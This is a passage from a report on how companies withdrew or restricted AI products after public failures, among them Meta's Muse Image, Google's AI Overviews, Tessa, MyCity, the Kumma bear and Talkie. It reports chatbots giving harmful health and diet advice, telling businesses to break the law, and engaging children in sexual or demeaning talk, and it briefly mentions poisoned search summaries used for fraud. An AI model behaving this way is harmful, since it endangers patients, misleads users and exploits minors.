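The function that Meta withdrew in July 2026 worked as designed, whereas Bing, Gemini and Apple's summaries all produced output that their makers had not intended.

Muse Image is an image generator that Meta launched on 7 July for its Meta AI assistant, Instagram and WhatsApp. In Meta AI, people could type @ and the name of a public Instagram account to make a new picture using photos from that account. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026), published the next day, reported that Meta had turned this function on by default for all public accounts. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) specifies that it covered adults' accounts.

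The account's owner got no notification. A CNET reporter took less than a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate, and the colleague did not know until someone told her, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Owners could opt out, but MacRumors found that some could not yet see the setting because it was still rolling out. Opting out did not delete pictures that others had already made.

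Several organizations objected within three days. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to ask people for consent first. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told its members on 9 July to opt out. Meta initially defended the feature by citing its built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Those protections did not address the objection about consent, which applied to harmless pictures too.

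On 10 July Axios reported that Meta had not changed its policy and quoted Alexandr Wang, the head of the lab that built the model, on "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". Meta removed the function that afternoon. In an update at the top of *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta acknowledged that the function had "missed the mark" and was "no longer available". Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision.

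Meta removed one function and kept the rest of Muse Image. In the same post, it still advertises more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories, image generation in WhatsApp chats, and tools for editing existing photos, and it announces expansion to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. People can still upload photos, so someone could presumably use a stranger's face by saving a picture from Instagram and uploading it, though this is less convenient and Meta's filters may block some uses.

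It is also unclear what happened to the pictures people made during those three days. Meta's update doesn't mention them, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many there were or how many accounts they drew on.

When Meta removed the function, it rewrote the launch post and cut the passage inviting users to @-mention Instagram accounts. Meta noted the change, but the original wording survives only because outlets such as MacRumors had quoted it. Secondary accounts can also get details wrong. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) wrote that the function lasted a week, but the two times on Meta's post are just over three days apart.

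Lacsina wrote in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* that Meta had told the news site TechCrunch it was pausing the rollout and would decide later whether to bring the feature back. Meta's own update, however, contains nothing about a pause.

The function does not seem to have returned by late November 2026. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* then described an opt-in system. People who want to appear in pictures take photos of themselves in the app and choose who may use them: only themselves, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. They can delete pictures that include them. Users can still add another person by typing @ and a username, but only if that person has given permission. This is close to what CAA had asked for. The page does not show when Meta introduced the system, however, so the July backlash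 may not have caused it.

On 24 November, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* on a Muse product separate from Muse Image, a personal AI agent that sorts through a user's saved Instagram posts. Its arrival on Instagram did not restore the function that Meta had removed.

### Fast limits and slow returns

Each company's first change was crude. Microsoft limited the number of turns in a chat, Google blocked a whole category of images, Apple turned off summaries for one group of apps, and Meta removed a feature. The companies could make these changes within days or weeks largely because they didn't have to work out how to repair the model first. Google acted even faster with an AI image tool in Google Earth, which it removed on 31 July 2026, a day after launch. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reported that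 Google did so because people were sharing fake satellite images that appeared to break its rules.

Restoring a feature took months because the company first had to fix it, or at least make a change it could present as a fix. Bing's cap was a partial exception. Microsoft could raise it gradually and watch the results, while Google and Apple had to decide when a feature was good enough to switch back on.

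Only Meta's feature has not returned, perhaps because its problem was an unpopular design rather than a malfunction. Microsoft, Google and Apple still wanted to offer long chats, pictures of people and news summaries, and from the start they described their limits as temporary or open to revision. People objected to Meta's feature even when it worked as intended, so a better model would not have helped. Meta would have had to ask account owners for permission first, which would have left far fewer accounts available. With only four cases, this explanation is plausible but unproven.

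Fast reversals are also easier to find than slow ones because the OECD monitor has a four-day limit on adding articles to an event. The monitor's entries for Muse Image, *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash* (2026), and for Google Earth, *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026), each record both the failure and the withdrawal. Apple's suspension would have come a month too late to be added to the entry for the BBC's complaint, so a search of the monitor would make a typical response look quicker than it is.

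The table gives the response times as far as the dates allow.

| Feature | Response time | Type of change | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, long conversations | 1 day after the Times account, several days after the first user posts | Restriction to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day | Limits began to rise within a week and reached 30 and 300 later in 2023 |
| Gemini, images of people | A few days at most | Restriction: no images of people | From 28 August 2024, with a new model and for paying users first |
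| Apple, news summaries | At least 33 days for software testers, 44 for everyone else | Restriction: no summaries for news and entertainment apps | September 2025, by choice and with a warning |
| Muse Image, use of public Instagram accounts | 2 to 3 days | Withdrawal of one function | No sign of a return by late November 2026 |
| Google Earth, AI-generated satellite images | 1 day or less | Withdrawal | No date in Google's statement, which promised stronger safeguards |

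## Google's AI Overviews: repeated exposure of a feature that kept growing

Google paused Gemini's pictures of people within days, but it has kept AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, running through more than two years of bad publicity. The summaries launched across the United States in May 2024, and within about two weeks people were sharing ones that suggested eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that summaries had given wrong advice for people with cancer and liver disease. Google made changes after both episodes, mostly by limiting which searches produce a summary. Over the same period the feature grew to more than two billion monthly users.

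### How a joke becomes advice

A chatbot that relies only on its training can invent facts. Google tried to avoid this by tying each summary to web pages. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from May 2024, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the process works roughly as follows:

- Google's systems estimate whether a summary would add anything to the ordinary results and whether it is likely to be good. For many searches they show none.
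- The ranking systems behind ordinary Google searches find relevant pages.
- A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes a short answer based on those pages.
- The answer appears above the ordinary results, with links to its sources.

This makes invented facts less likely, but it doesn't help when the page itself is a joke. Google's own example is the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had written seriously about this, a situation Google calls a "data void", but a geological software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject. The piece matched the question closely and few other pages did, so the summary drew on it and linked to it. The advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza came from a discussion forum in much the same way. In both cases the summary reflected its source, so checking the summary against the source would not have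 caught the mistake.

### Google's changes in May 2024

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published the post on 30 May, as SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) confirms. Google wrote that people had been sharing odd answers "in the last week" and that it had already made more than a dozen technical improvements. The response time was therefore probably about a week. The post describes only some of the changes:

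- Google got better at detecting nonsensical questions, which should not produce a summary.
- It limited the use of satire and humour.
- It limited user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers that could give misleading advice.
- It stopped showing summaries for some searches where they had not been helpful.
- It added restrictions for health searches, on top of existing safeguards.

Google accepted that the rock and glue answers were real. It said that summaries about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared, and that the screenshots of them were fake. It encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. That test became unreliable once Google changed the feature, because a missing summary could mean either that the screenshot was fake or that Google had fixed the problem.

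The post doesn't give error rates from before and after the changes, or the share of searches that produced a summary. The summaries may already have become less common before the worst publicity. On 19 May, 9to5Google (2024) wrote that they seemed less common than in the trial version Google had launched a year earlier. The site didn't measure this, but if its impression was right, at least part of the decline can't have been a reaction to the rocks and glue answers.

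### Growth after the first exposure

At launch, Google expected the summaries to reach more than a billion people by the end of 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. It did not publicly lower its ambitions after the bad publicity. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users* reports Google's figures of 1.5 billion monthly users in May 2025 and 2 billion soon afterwards, in 200 countries. Xu and colleagues date the 2 billion figure to July 2025.

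Google also built more of its search business around AI. PPC Land (2026) reported that in May 2026 Google replaced the default AI model in Search and announced that AI Mode, a separate search option that works more like a chatbot, had passed one billion monthly users. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports that in October chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI features with the strongest annual growth in search queries in five years.

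Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* predicted in 2024 that Google would pause or reverse course only when doing so benefited Google, and noted that the company was preparing to put advertisements in the summaries. The feature's later growth is consistent with that prediction but doesn't establish Google's motives, since a company that believed it had fixed the problem would also have expanded the feature.

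Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 7.5% for searches about politics. The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, but health searches had a higher rate of 26.6%, based on a sample of only 278.

### The Guardian's health investigation

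The OECD monitor's entry for the Guardian's investigation, the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), dates from 2 January 2026. The newspaper had run a range of health searches and asked charities and medical experts to review the summaries. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* describes several of the examples:

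- One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment.
- Another listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, said was wrong.
- Some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders contained what Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind called "very dangerous advice".

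The investigation also covered searches for the normal range of liver blood tests. The summaries gave many numbers but didn't explain that the normal range can vary with a patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. A person with liver disease could wrongly conclude that their results were fine and put off seeing a doctor.

These errors were harder to dismiss than the ones from 2024. Google had reasonably pointed out that practically nobody asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots went viral, but patients have good reason to look up their test results. Health searches were also especially likely to produce a summary. According to Search Engine Journal, an analysis of 146 million results pages by Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, found summaries on 44.1% of medical searches, more than double the overall rate.

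Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful. It later added that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). For the liver tests, both sides could be partly right, because every number in a table of normal ranges can be correct for some people and still mislead a reader to whom it doesn't apply.

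On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that summaries no longer appeared for two searches, which asked for the normal ranges of "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Google therefore took at most nine days to respond.

The removal was very narrow at first. The Guardian still got summaries when it searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which abbreviate "liver function test". Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) took this as evidence that Google had blocked particular phrases rather than a type of health search. But TechCrunch tried the same variations several hours after the Guardian's report and got no summaries, according to TechBriefly (2026). Google may have extended the block after reading the article, or the summaries may have been appearing inconsistently, since the Guardian had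 found that repeating a search could give a different result.

Gizmodo checked on Tuesday morning and found that the two original searches still had no summary. Users could still get an AI answer to the liver searches through Google's AI Mode. Gizmodo, Android Authority and TechBriefly mention no removals for the pancreatic cancer, vaginal cancer or mental health searches. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust called the change "excellent news", but said Google could "just shut off the AI Overviews" for a single search without dealing with the wider problem of AI health summaries.

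### Fixing a query, a class or the system

Hebditch's complaint depends on distinguishing three levels of fix. A query-level fix changes the result for one or more specific wordings of a search. A class-level fix covers a recognisable group of searches or sources, such as nonsensical questions or forum posts. A system-level fix changes the model or the search process behind every summary.

Google wrote in 2024 that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one". The changes it listed that May mostly support this, but the first liver-test removals look like fixes to individual queries. The table classifies each action, using the report's wider categories of patch and restriction for the outcome.

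| Date | Google's action | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Acted on individual summaries that broke its content policies | Query | Restriction |
| May 2024 | Improved detection of nonsensical questions, so that they don't produce summaries | Class | Restriction |
| May 2024 | Limited satire and some user-generated content | Class | Patch |
| May 2024 | Showed fewer summaries for health and for searches where they had been unhelpful | Class | Restriction |
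| By 11 January 2026 | Removed summaries for two liver-test searches | Query | Restriction |
| Later on 11 January 2026, if deliberate | Removed summaries for reworded liver-test searches | Query, or a very narrow class | Restriction |
| Between October 2025 and February 2026 | Moved the summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 | System | Model upgrade with no known link to an exposure |
| May 2026 | Replaced the default AI model in Search | System | Model upgrade with no known link to an exposure |

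Some of the 2024 improvements that Google didn't describe may have been system-level too.

Outsiders can partly work out the level of a fix by testing similar searches. If "liver blood tests" has no summary but "lft reference range" does, the fix covers only a phrase. If no blood test produces a summary, Google has probably blocked the whole class of searches. If the liver summary comes back and explains how the ranges vary, the system may have improved, or Google may have corrected only that answer.

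A query-level fix is fast and unlikely to break anything else, but somebody has to find each bad answer first. Class-level fixes also catch mistakes that nobody has reported, but they remove some useful summaries. System-level changes affect the most answers and are the hardest to judge from a few examples, because they can improve one aspect of the answers and worsen another.

### Tests and complaints later in 2026

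The move to Gemini 3 seems to have had a mixed effect. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the summaries with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions written by OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025, under Gemini 2, to 91% in February 2026, under Gemini 3.

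*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is Oumi's own account. Oumi could compare the two versions directly on 158 questions. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 11% to 6%, while the share that were correct but contained at least one claim their sources didn't support rose from 37% to 56%. The first change is about eight answers and the second about 30, so this small comparison is stronger evidence for the decline in support than for the gain in accuracy.

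Limiting satire and forum posts can't prevent the errors Google makes when it summarizes a good source incorrectly. In one case, Google found the right website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but still reported in its summary that there was no record of his membership.

Those limits seem to be having some effect. Xu and colleagues found that social media, forums and video sites supplied 14.2% of links in AI summaries, compared with 49.9% of links on the first page of ordinary results. They did not measure the share before May 2024, so the low figure may not result from the changes Google announced then.

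They also split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. In most of these cases the pages didn't mention the claim, and only 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers could not check social media posts, and weather pages had changed by the time they read them. Health claims had the highest rate of support of any topic, at about 95%.

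A harder test of health answers gave a worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions from HealthBench to Google in September 2026. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors list what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. Google produced a summary for 96.4% of the questions. For 2,065 of the summaries, the doctors had listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those summaries (about 13% of all the summaries graded) made such a claim.

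The summaries lost accuracy marks mostly for missing information rather than false statements, the same kind of fault the Guardian had found in the liver summaries. They did much better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of the relevant cases.

The 22.2% may not apply to ordinary health searches, because half of the questions had more than 31 words and an AI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. But Agnoli and colleagues found much the same pattern when they kept only the shorter questions, and GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with each other. Their study shows that similar faults were still common eight months after Google removed the liver summaries, although it didn't re-test the Guardian's searches.

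Other problems came to light without a systematic test. In September, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) described summaries that lent support to such theories. The same month, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported an FBI allegation that manipulated summaries had helped a man pose as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. The scheme may have exploited the same weakness as the rock question. A few planted pages can supply the answer when hardly any genuine ones cover the subject.

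*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported the first such ruling in June. By late October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026). That makes it harder for Google to argue that it only passes on what other websites publish.

### Rare errors and very large numbers

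Google's main defence is that bad summaries are rare. In May 2024 it reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with a summary. At that rate, a billion unique queries with summaries a day would produce fewer than 143 violations a day.

But this figure covers only violations that Google found, such as harmful or obscene content, not ordinary mistakes. A wrong date would not count, and Google might not count the liver ranges either, given what its clinicians concluded. Google has also said that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it has long shown above some results, but its post gave no numbers for either feature.

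Critics start from the number of searches instead. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) uses Oumi's test to estimate up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or roughly 600 million a day. At a 9% error rate, that implies about 2.5 trillion summaries a year.

Both numbers could be much too high. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The Decoder adds that the test includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Webb answers that Gemini's scores differ by only about three percentage points on Google's corrected version. That addresses the objection about mistakes but not the one about unusual questions, since Google selected its version from the same set.

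Still, the critics' argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because even a very low error rate can affect a lot of people. If the real error rate were a tenth of Oumi's and Google showed a quarter as many summaries as Chandler's figure implies, Google would still give about 15 million wrong answers a day.

Any total also treats all errors as equal. One answer in Oumi's test gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, which will rarely matter, while bad dietary advice could leave a cancer patient unable to have treatment. Readers may also be less likely to notice a mistake in a summary than in ordinary search results. A post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog argues that the summaries replace browsing several sources with a single answer that looks definitive. Agnoli and colleagues want Google to switch the summaries off, or refer people to a doctor, when a health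 question is too complex or risky. That class-level restriction would be much broader than removing the summaries from a few liver-test searches.

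## Products that depend on another company's model or store: Tessa, MyCity, Kumma and Talkie

Google builds the model behind AI Overviews, runs the search engine and decides which searches get a summary, so no other company can switch the feature off. Many organisations that offer a chatbot have less control because they use another company's model or reach their customers through another company's store, and that company can cut them off.

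The table lists four products of this kind and shows who could have stopped each one and who did.

| Product | Offered by | Others with the power to stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot | A US charity | Cass, the company that ran the software | The charity withdrew it about a day after a user's posts |
| MyCity chatbot | New York City | Microsoft, which supplied the AI service | The city kept it online, and a new mayor announced a shutdown 22 months later |
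| Kumma, a talking teddy bear | FoloToy, a toymaker | OpenAI, which supplied the default model | FoloToy suspended sales and OpenAI suspended access within days, and the bear was back on sale the same month |
| Talkie, a companion app | MiniMax, through a subsidiary | Apple and Google, which run the app stores | Apple removed it worldwide, while Google still listed it in the US on 28 November 2026 |

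### Tessa: a script with a new part

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered the chatbot Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers led from Washington University in St. Louis designed it, and Cass, a mental health chatbot company, hosted it. In May 2023 Tessa was already in the news because NEDA was about to close its human-staffed helpline, and the press described the bot as a replacement.

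On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had told her how to lose weight. It had advised her to count calories, weigh herself regularly and maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Many diet plans contain the same advice, but it can cause a relapse in someone with an eating disorder. The Daily Dot reported that a NEDA official called Maxwell's account a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing screenshots. On 30 May NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down "until further notice".

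The original Tessa could not have written that advice. It was a rule-based chatbot, meaning specialists wrote every message in advance and the software chose among them based on the user's replies. Such a bot can still send the wrong message if it misinterprets a reply. The researchers had tested this version in a randomised trial with about 700 women and found that it reduced concerns about weight and shape.

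NPR reported in June 2023 that Cass had upgraded its system in 2022 and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. When a user asked something outside the script, the software could now write its own answer. Tessa kept its name and its programme of lessons, so users had no obvious way to tell which answers a specialist had approved.

Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had ever told the charity about it and that it would not have approved it. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Either way, Cass had changed Tessa after the trial, so the trial results no longer described everything Tessa could do.

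NEDA's limited control over Tessa helps explain how quickly it acted. It could not rewrite Cass's software, but it could stop offering the bot. It also lost very little by doing so, because Tessa had reached only about 2,500 people, according to Thompson, and the charity did not depend on it for income. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 contested algorithms, classes Tessa as abandoned.

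### MyCity: wrong about the law and still online

New York City launched its chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners learn about permits and rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was supposed to draw on the city's web pages.

On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported with local partners that the bot was telling businesses to break the law. The bot said landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, all of which city or state law forbids. A landlord who followed the answer about vouchers could have illegally turned away a family on what looked like official advice.

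The city left the bot running and within days strengthened the warnings on the page, which told users that answers could be inaccurate or incomplete and that they should not treat them as legal advice. This did little for the people the city had built the bot for, because a shop owner who asks a government website whether the shop may refuse cash is asking for legal advice.

In the first re-tests, The Markup found more wrong answers on 2 April, and the Associated Press found others the next day. The bot said that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it as long as it told the customers. These tests are good evidence that the warnings did not fix the answers, but they took place only a few days after the exposure, so they don't show how the bot performed in 2025.

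Mayor Eric Adams argued that the city had to put new technology into use to find its faults. That argument is reasonable for a trial with volunteers, but weaker for a public service whose users ask because they don't know the law and so can't recognise a wrong answer.

Microsoft could presumably have ended the service too, but it told the Associated Press that it was working with the city to make the answers accurate and base them on official documents. A supplier has much less reason to drop a large government customer for bad legal answers than to drop a small toymaker for sexual ones, and suppliers' rules for customers mostly address abuse rather than inaccuracy.

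In January 2026, 22 months after the first report, The Markup and its partner The City reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut the bot down. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and presented the shutdown as a way to save money when the city had a large budget gap. The reports give no date for the shutdown, so it is announced but not confirmed. The Markup's reporting had made the bot an easy target, but it also took a new mayor and a budget gap for the city to announce a shutdown.

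### Kumma: suspended and back within two weeks

Kumma is a teddy bear with a microphone and speaker, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Its default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 13 November 2025 the education fund of PIRG, an American consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. Kumma had told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches in a home, and had discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on, much as Bing's chatbot had behaved worse in long chats.

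FoloToy and OpenAI both acted by about 14 November. FoloToy said it was suspending sales and starting a safety audit. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended the developer for breaking its policies.

The two measures reached different bears. A suspension of sales protects children who don't yet own one. It does nothing about a bear already in a child's bedroom, which would go on talking. OpenAI's measure could reach that bear because of how the toy works:

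- The bear records what the child says and sends it over the internet to FoloToy's system.
- That system passes the words to a language model, using a digital key that identifies FoloToy as the customer.
- The model's reply comes back the same way, and the bear reads it aloud.

If OpenAI cancels FoloToy's API key, every bear that relies on OpenAI's models stops answering at once, including those sold months earlier. Unlike a newspaper article, cancelling the key can disable the bears without FoloToy's agreement and without parents installing anything.

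The effect was brief. Around 24 November, FoloToy put Kumma back on sale after what it described as a week of review, testing and stronger safety rules. Futurism reported that the company's web portal offered GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. That suggests OpenAI had restored access, although companies can sometimes reach a model through a reseller. OpenAI had not published any test that FoloToy would need to pass, so outsiders could not tell what had changed between the suspension and the return.

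The portal also shows why a supplier's power is limited. An owner could choose among models, so the bear did not depend on any one of them. If OpenAI had permanently cut off FoloToy's access to its models, the toymaker could have connected the same bear to a competitor's model or to one that anyone can download and run. Parents would then have had a toy with the same name and appearance but untested behaviour.

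Other toys had similar faults, which OpenAI's action against one customer had not addressed. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) covered a further round of PIRG tests in December 2025, a month after the Kumma report.

### Talkie: removed from one store

Talkie lets people chat with invented characters, many of them romantic, and create their own. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, owns it and operates it through a subsidiary in Singapore. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026) gives an estimate of about 11 million monthly users across the app and website in October 2026.

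The Australian broadcaster ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, investigated Talkie together. They collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States who had found sexual or abusive conversations on their children's phones, and they obtained company documents. The documents showed that people spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

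Both app stores rated Talkie 18+ in at least some countries, which was supposed to keep children out, but users stated their own age. Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found that Google's American store still rated it "Teen" on 28 November. The Chinese news article *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (凤凰网, 2026) cites a finding by the British regulator Ofcom that about 3% of UK children aged 8 to 14 had visited Talkie in a single month.

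Apple confirmed that it had removed Talkie worldwide and gave sexual content as the reason. The investigation had also found other problems. One mother discovered that a character called Max had told her 12-year-old daughter she was worthless, after the girl asked for the harshest thing it could say. When the girl said she was crying, Max apologised, called her beautiful and said she belonged to it, according to 凤凰网. Talkie's own rules forbid humiliating minors, but nothing in that exchange is necessarily sexual. MiniMax could therefore remove everything Apple objected to and still offer a character that behaves like Max.

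Reports differ on when Apple removed Talkie from the App Store. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) cites CompanionHunt, a tracking site that recorded the app disappearing between 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores that carried it. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) says only "Wednesday", which could be 18 or 25 November. A Reuters story of 27 November, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), says that Apple removed the app "this week" and that the investigation was published on Wednesday, 25 November.

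The tracking data is the most specific evidence, and it fits the account in 凤凰网 that the app disappeared the day after reporters sent Apple their findings. If the data is right, Apple removed Talkie about a week before the investigation was published. Apple would then have been reacting to the reporters' questions, and perhaps to the coming article, but not to public anger.

Talkie had also had bad publicity well before November. In February 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned of "pretty sketchy content" on the app in its privacy guide. Months before Apple acted, the Herald Sun's *Inside the ‘AI playground’* reported a mother's account of a character that encouraged her 13-year-old daughter to "shower" with it and suggested that she upload pictures of herself. Apple seems to have acted in November because somebody put the evidence directly to it, as a company that could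 remove the app, and asked what it was going to do.

People who had already installed Talkie on an iPhone could keep using it, according to Faisal. On 25 November it was also still available on the web and on Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads. A child without the app could open the website in an iPhone's browser.

MiniMax's service then closed part of that gap by blocking web users in Australia and the UK by 27 November, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). The two newsrooms are based in those countries, and both countries have active online safety regulators, so either publicity or fear of the regulators could explain the block. The report doesn't mention the United States, the Philippines or Mexico, where Talkie is especially popular.

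Prokerala reports that Apple had already removed Talkie in 2024 over objectionable material made by users, and that MiniMax launched a new version in 2025. The first removal kept the app off the store for a year or so at most. Mozilla had reviewed the app as "Talkie Soulful AI", and the one that disappeared in 2026 was called "Talkie Lab — AI Playground". The second investigation found the same general kind of problem in the successor.

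### What a store or supplier can do

Publicity works on companies that care about their reputation and can be identified, but some makers of AI products can't be. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes a BBC test of a plush toy for children aged three. When asked about sex, the toy gave a reply meant for someone in a self-harm crisis. Nobody could find out who made it, so there was no company to apologise, patch the toy or answer questions.

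A shop can still remove a product. In early November 2026 Byline Times, a British news site, asked Amazon about a Luocute toy bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised answers. Amazon then began removing the toy, according to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*. As with Talkie, the removal came soon after reporters' questions. But eBay sold the bunny too, and Mortimer counted at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Amazon's decision covered only one listing, so the others still had to be found one at a time.

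Stores and suppliers can also act faster than the maker because they usually have less to lose. Talkie and Xingye brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, whereas one companion app is a tiny part of Apple's business. Apple apparently removed Talkie a day after seeing the evidence, but it took more than a month to suspend its own faulty news summaries, after first promising only a clearer label. The difference is partly technical because delisting an app is simpler than changing a phone's software.

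A model supplier can stop products that people already own from responding, but the maker can switch to another model. When a store removes an app, iPhone users can't easily get it elsewhere, but installed copies keep working. Removal may also make those copies harder to fix, because developers normally deliver updates, such as a better age check, through the store. MiniMax can still change how Talkie's characters behave, because it controls that from its own servers.

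Neither a store nor a supplier controls where users go after a removal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found in June that as the most popular companion platforms became stricter, people they had banned were moving to uncensored ones. A single developer in Paris built one of the smaller services, Seewa AI, in three weeks. It told users that their conversations were encrypted, but the developer could read all of them. A removal could therefore send some users to a service with weaker protections and no reputation to defend. However, the Bureau's finding concerns banned users, and nobody has yet shown how many Talkie users moved to uncensored platforms.

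A law can cover competing apps that one store's decision doesn't affect. In July 2026 China banned intimate relationships between companion apps and minors and required safeguards against emotional dependency. The rules applied to Xingye, and ChinaTechNews.com reports that ByteDance and Alibaba responded by switching off humanlike or customised agents in their apps. Talkie, which MiniMax offers abroad, stayed on Apple's store for another four months.

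On 27 November, after a tester got an AI toy to repeat a request for a child to jump off a balcony, 52 members of both houses of the British Parliament called for AI toys to be taken off sale until they are proven safe, according to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*. Sellers would then need evidence that a toy was safe before it reached a child, rather than reporters having to find unsafe toys already in the shops. The proposal would still need a way to deal with a toy that passes its test and later gets a different model, as Tessa did when Cass upgraded its software.

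## Character.AI and Meta AI: harmful conversations with minors

Character.AI, an American companion app like Talkie, stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025, 13 months after a mother sued the company over her son's suicide. It had already made three smaller changes that still allowed these chats. Meta took a similar step in January 2026. Reporters had exposed problems with Meta's chatbots twice in 2025, first by testing them and then by reporting on an internal rulebook, which drew a much larger response.

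### Character.AI's four changes

Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, launched Character.AI in 2021 (*Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, CNN story in Egypt Independent, 2026). Users talk to characters, often modelled on celebrities or fictional figures, or create their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character from *Game of Thrones*.

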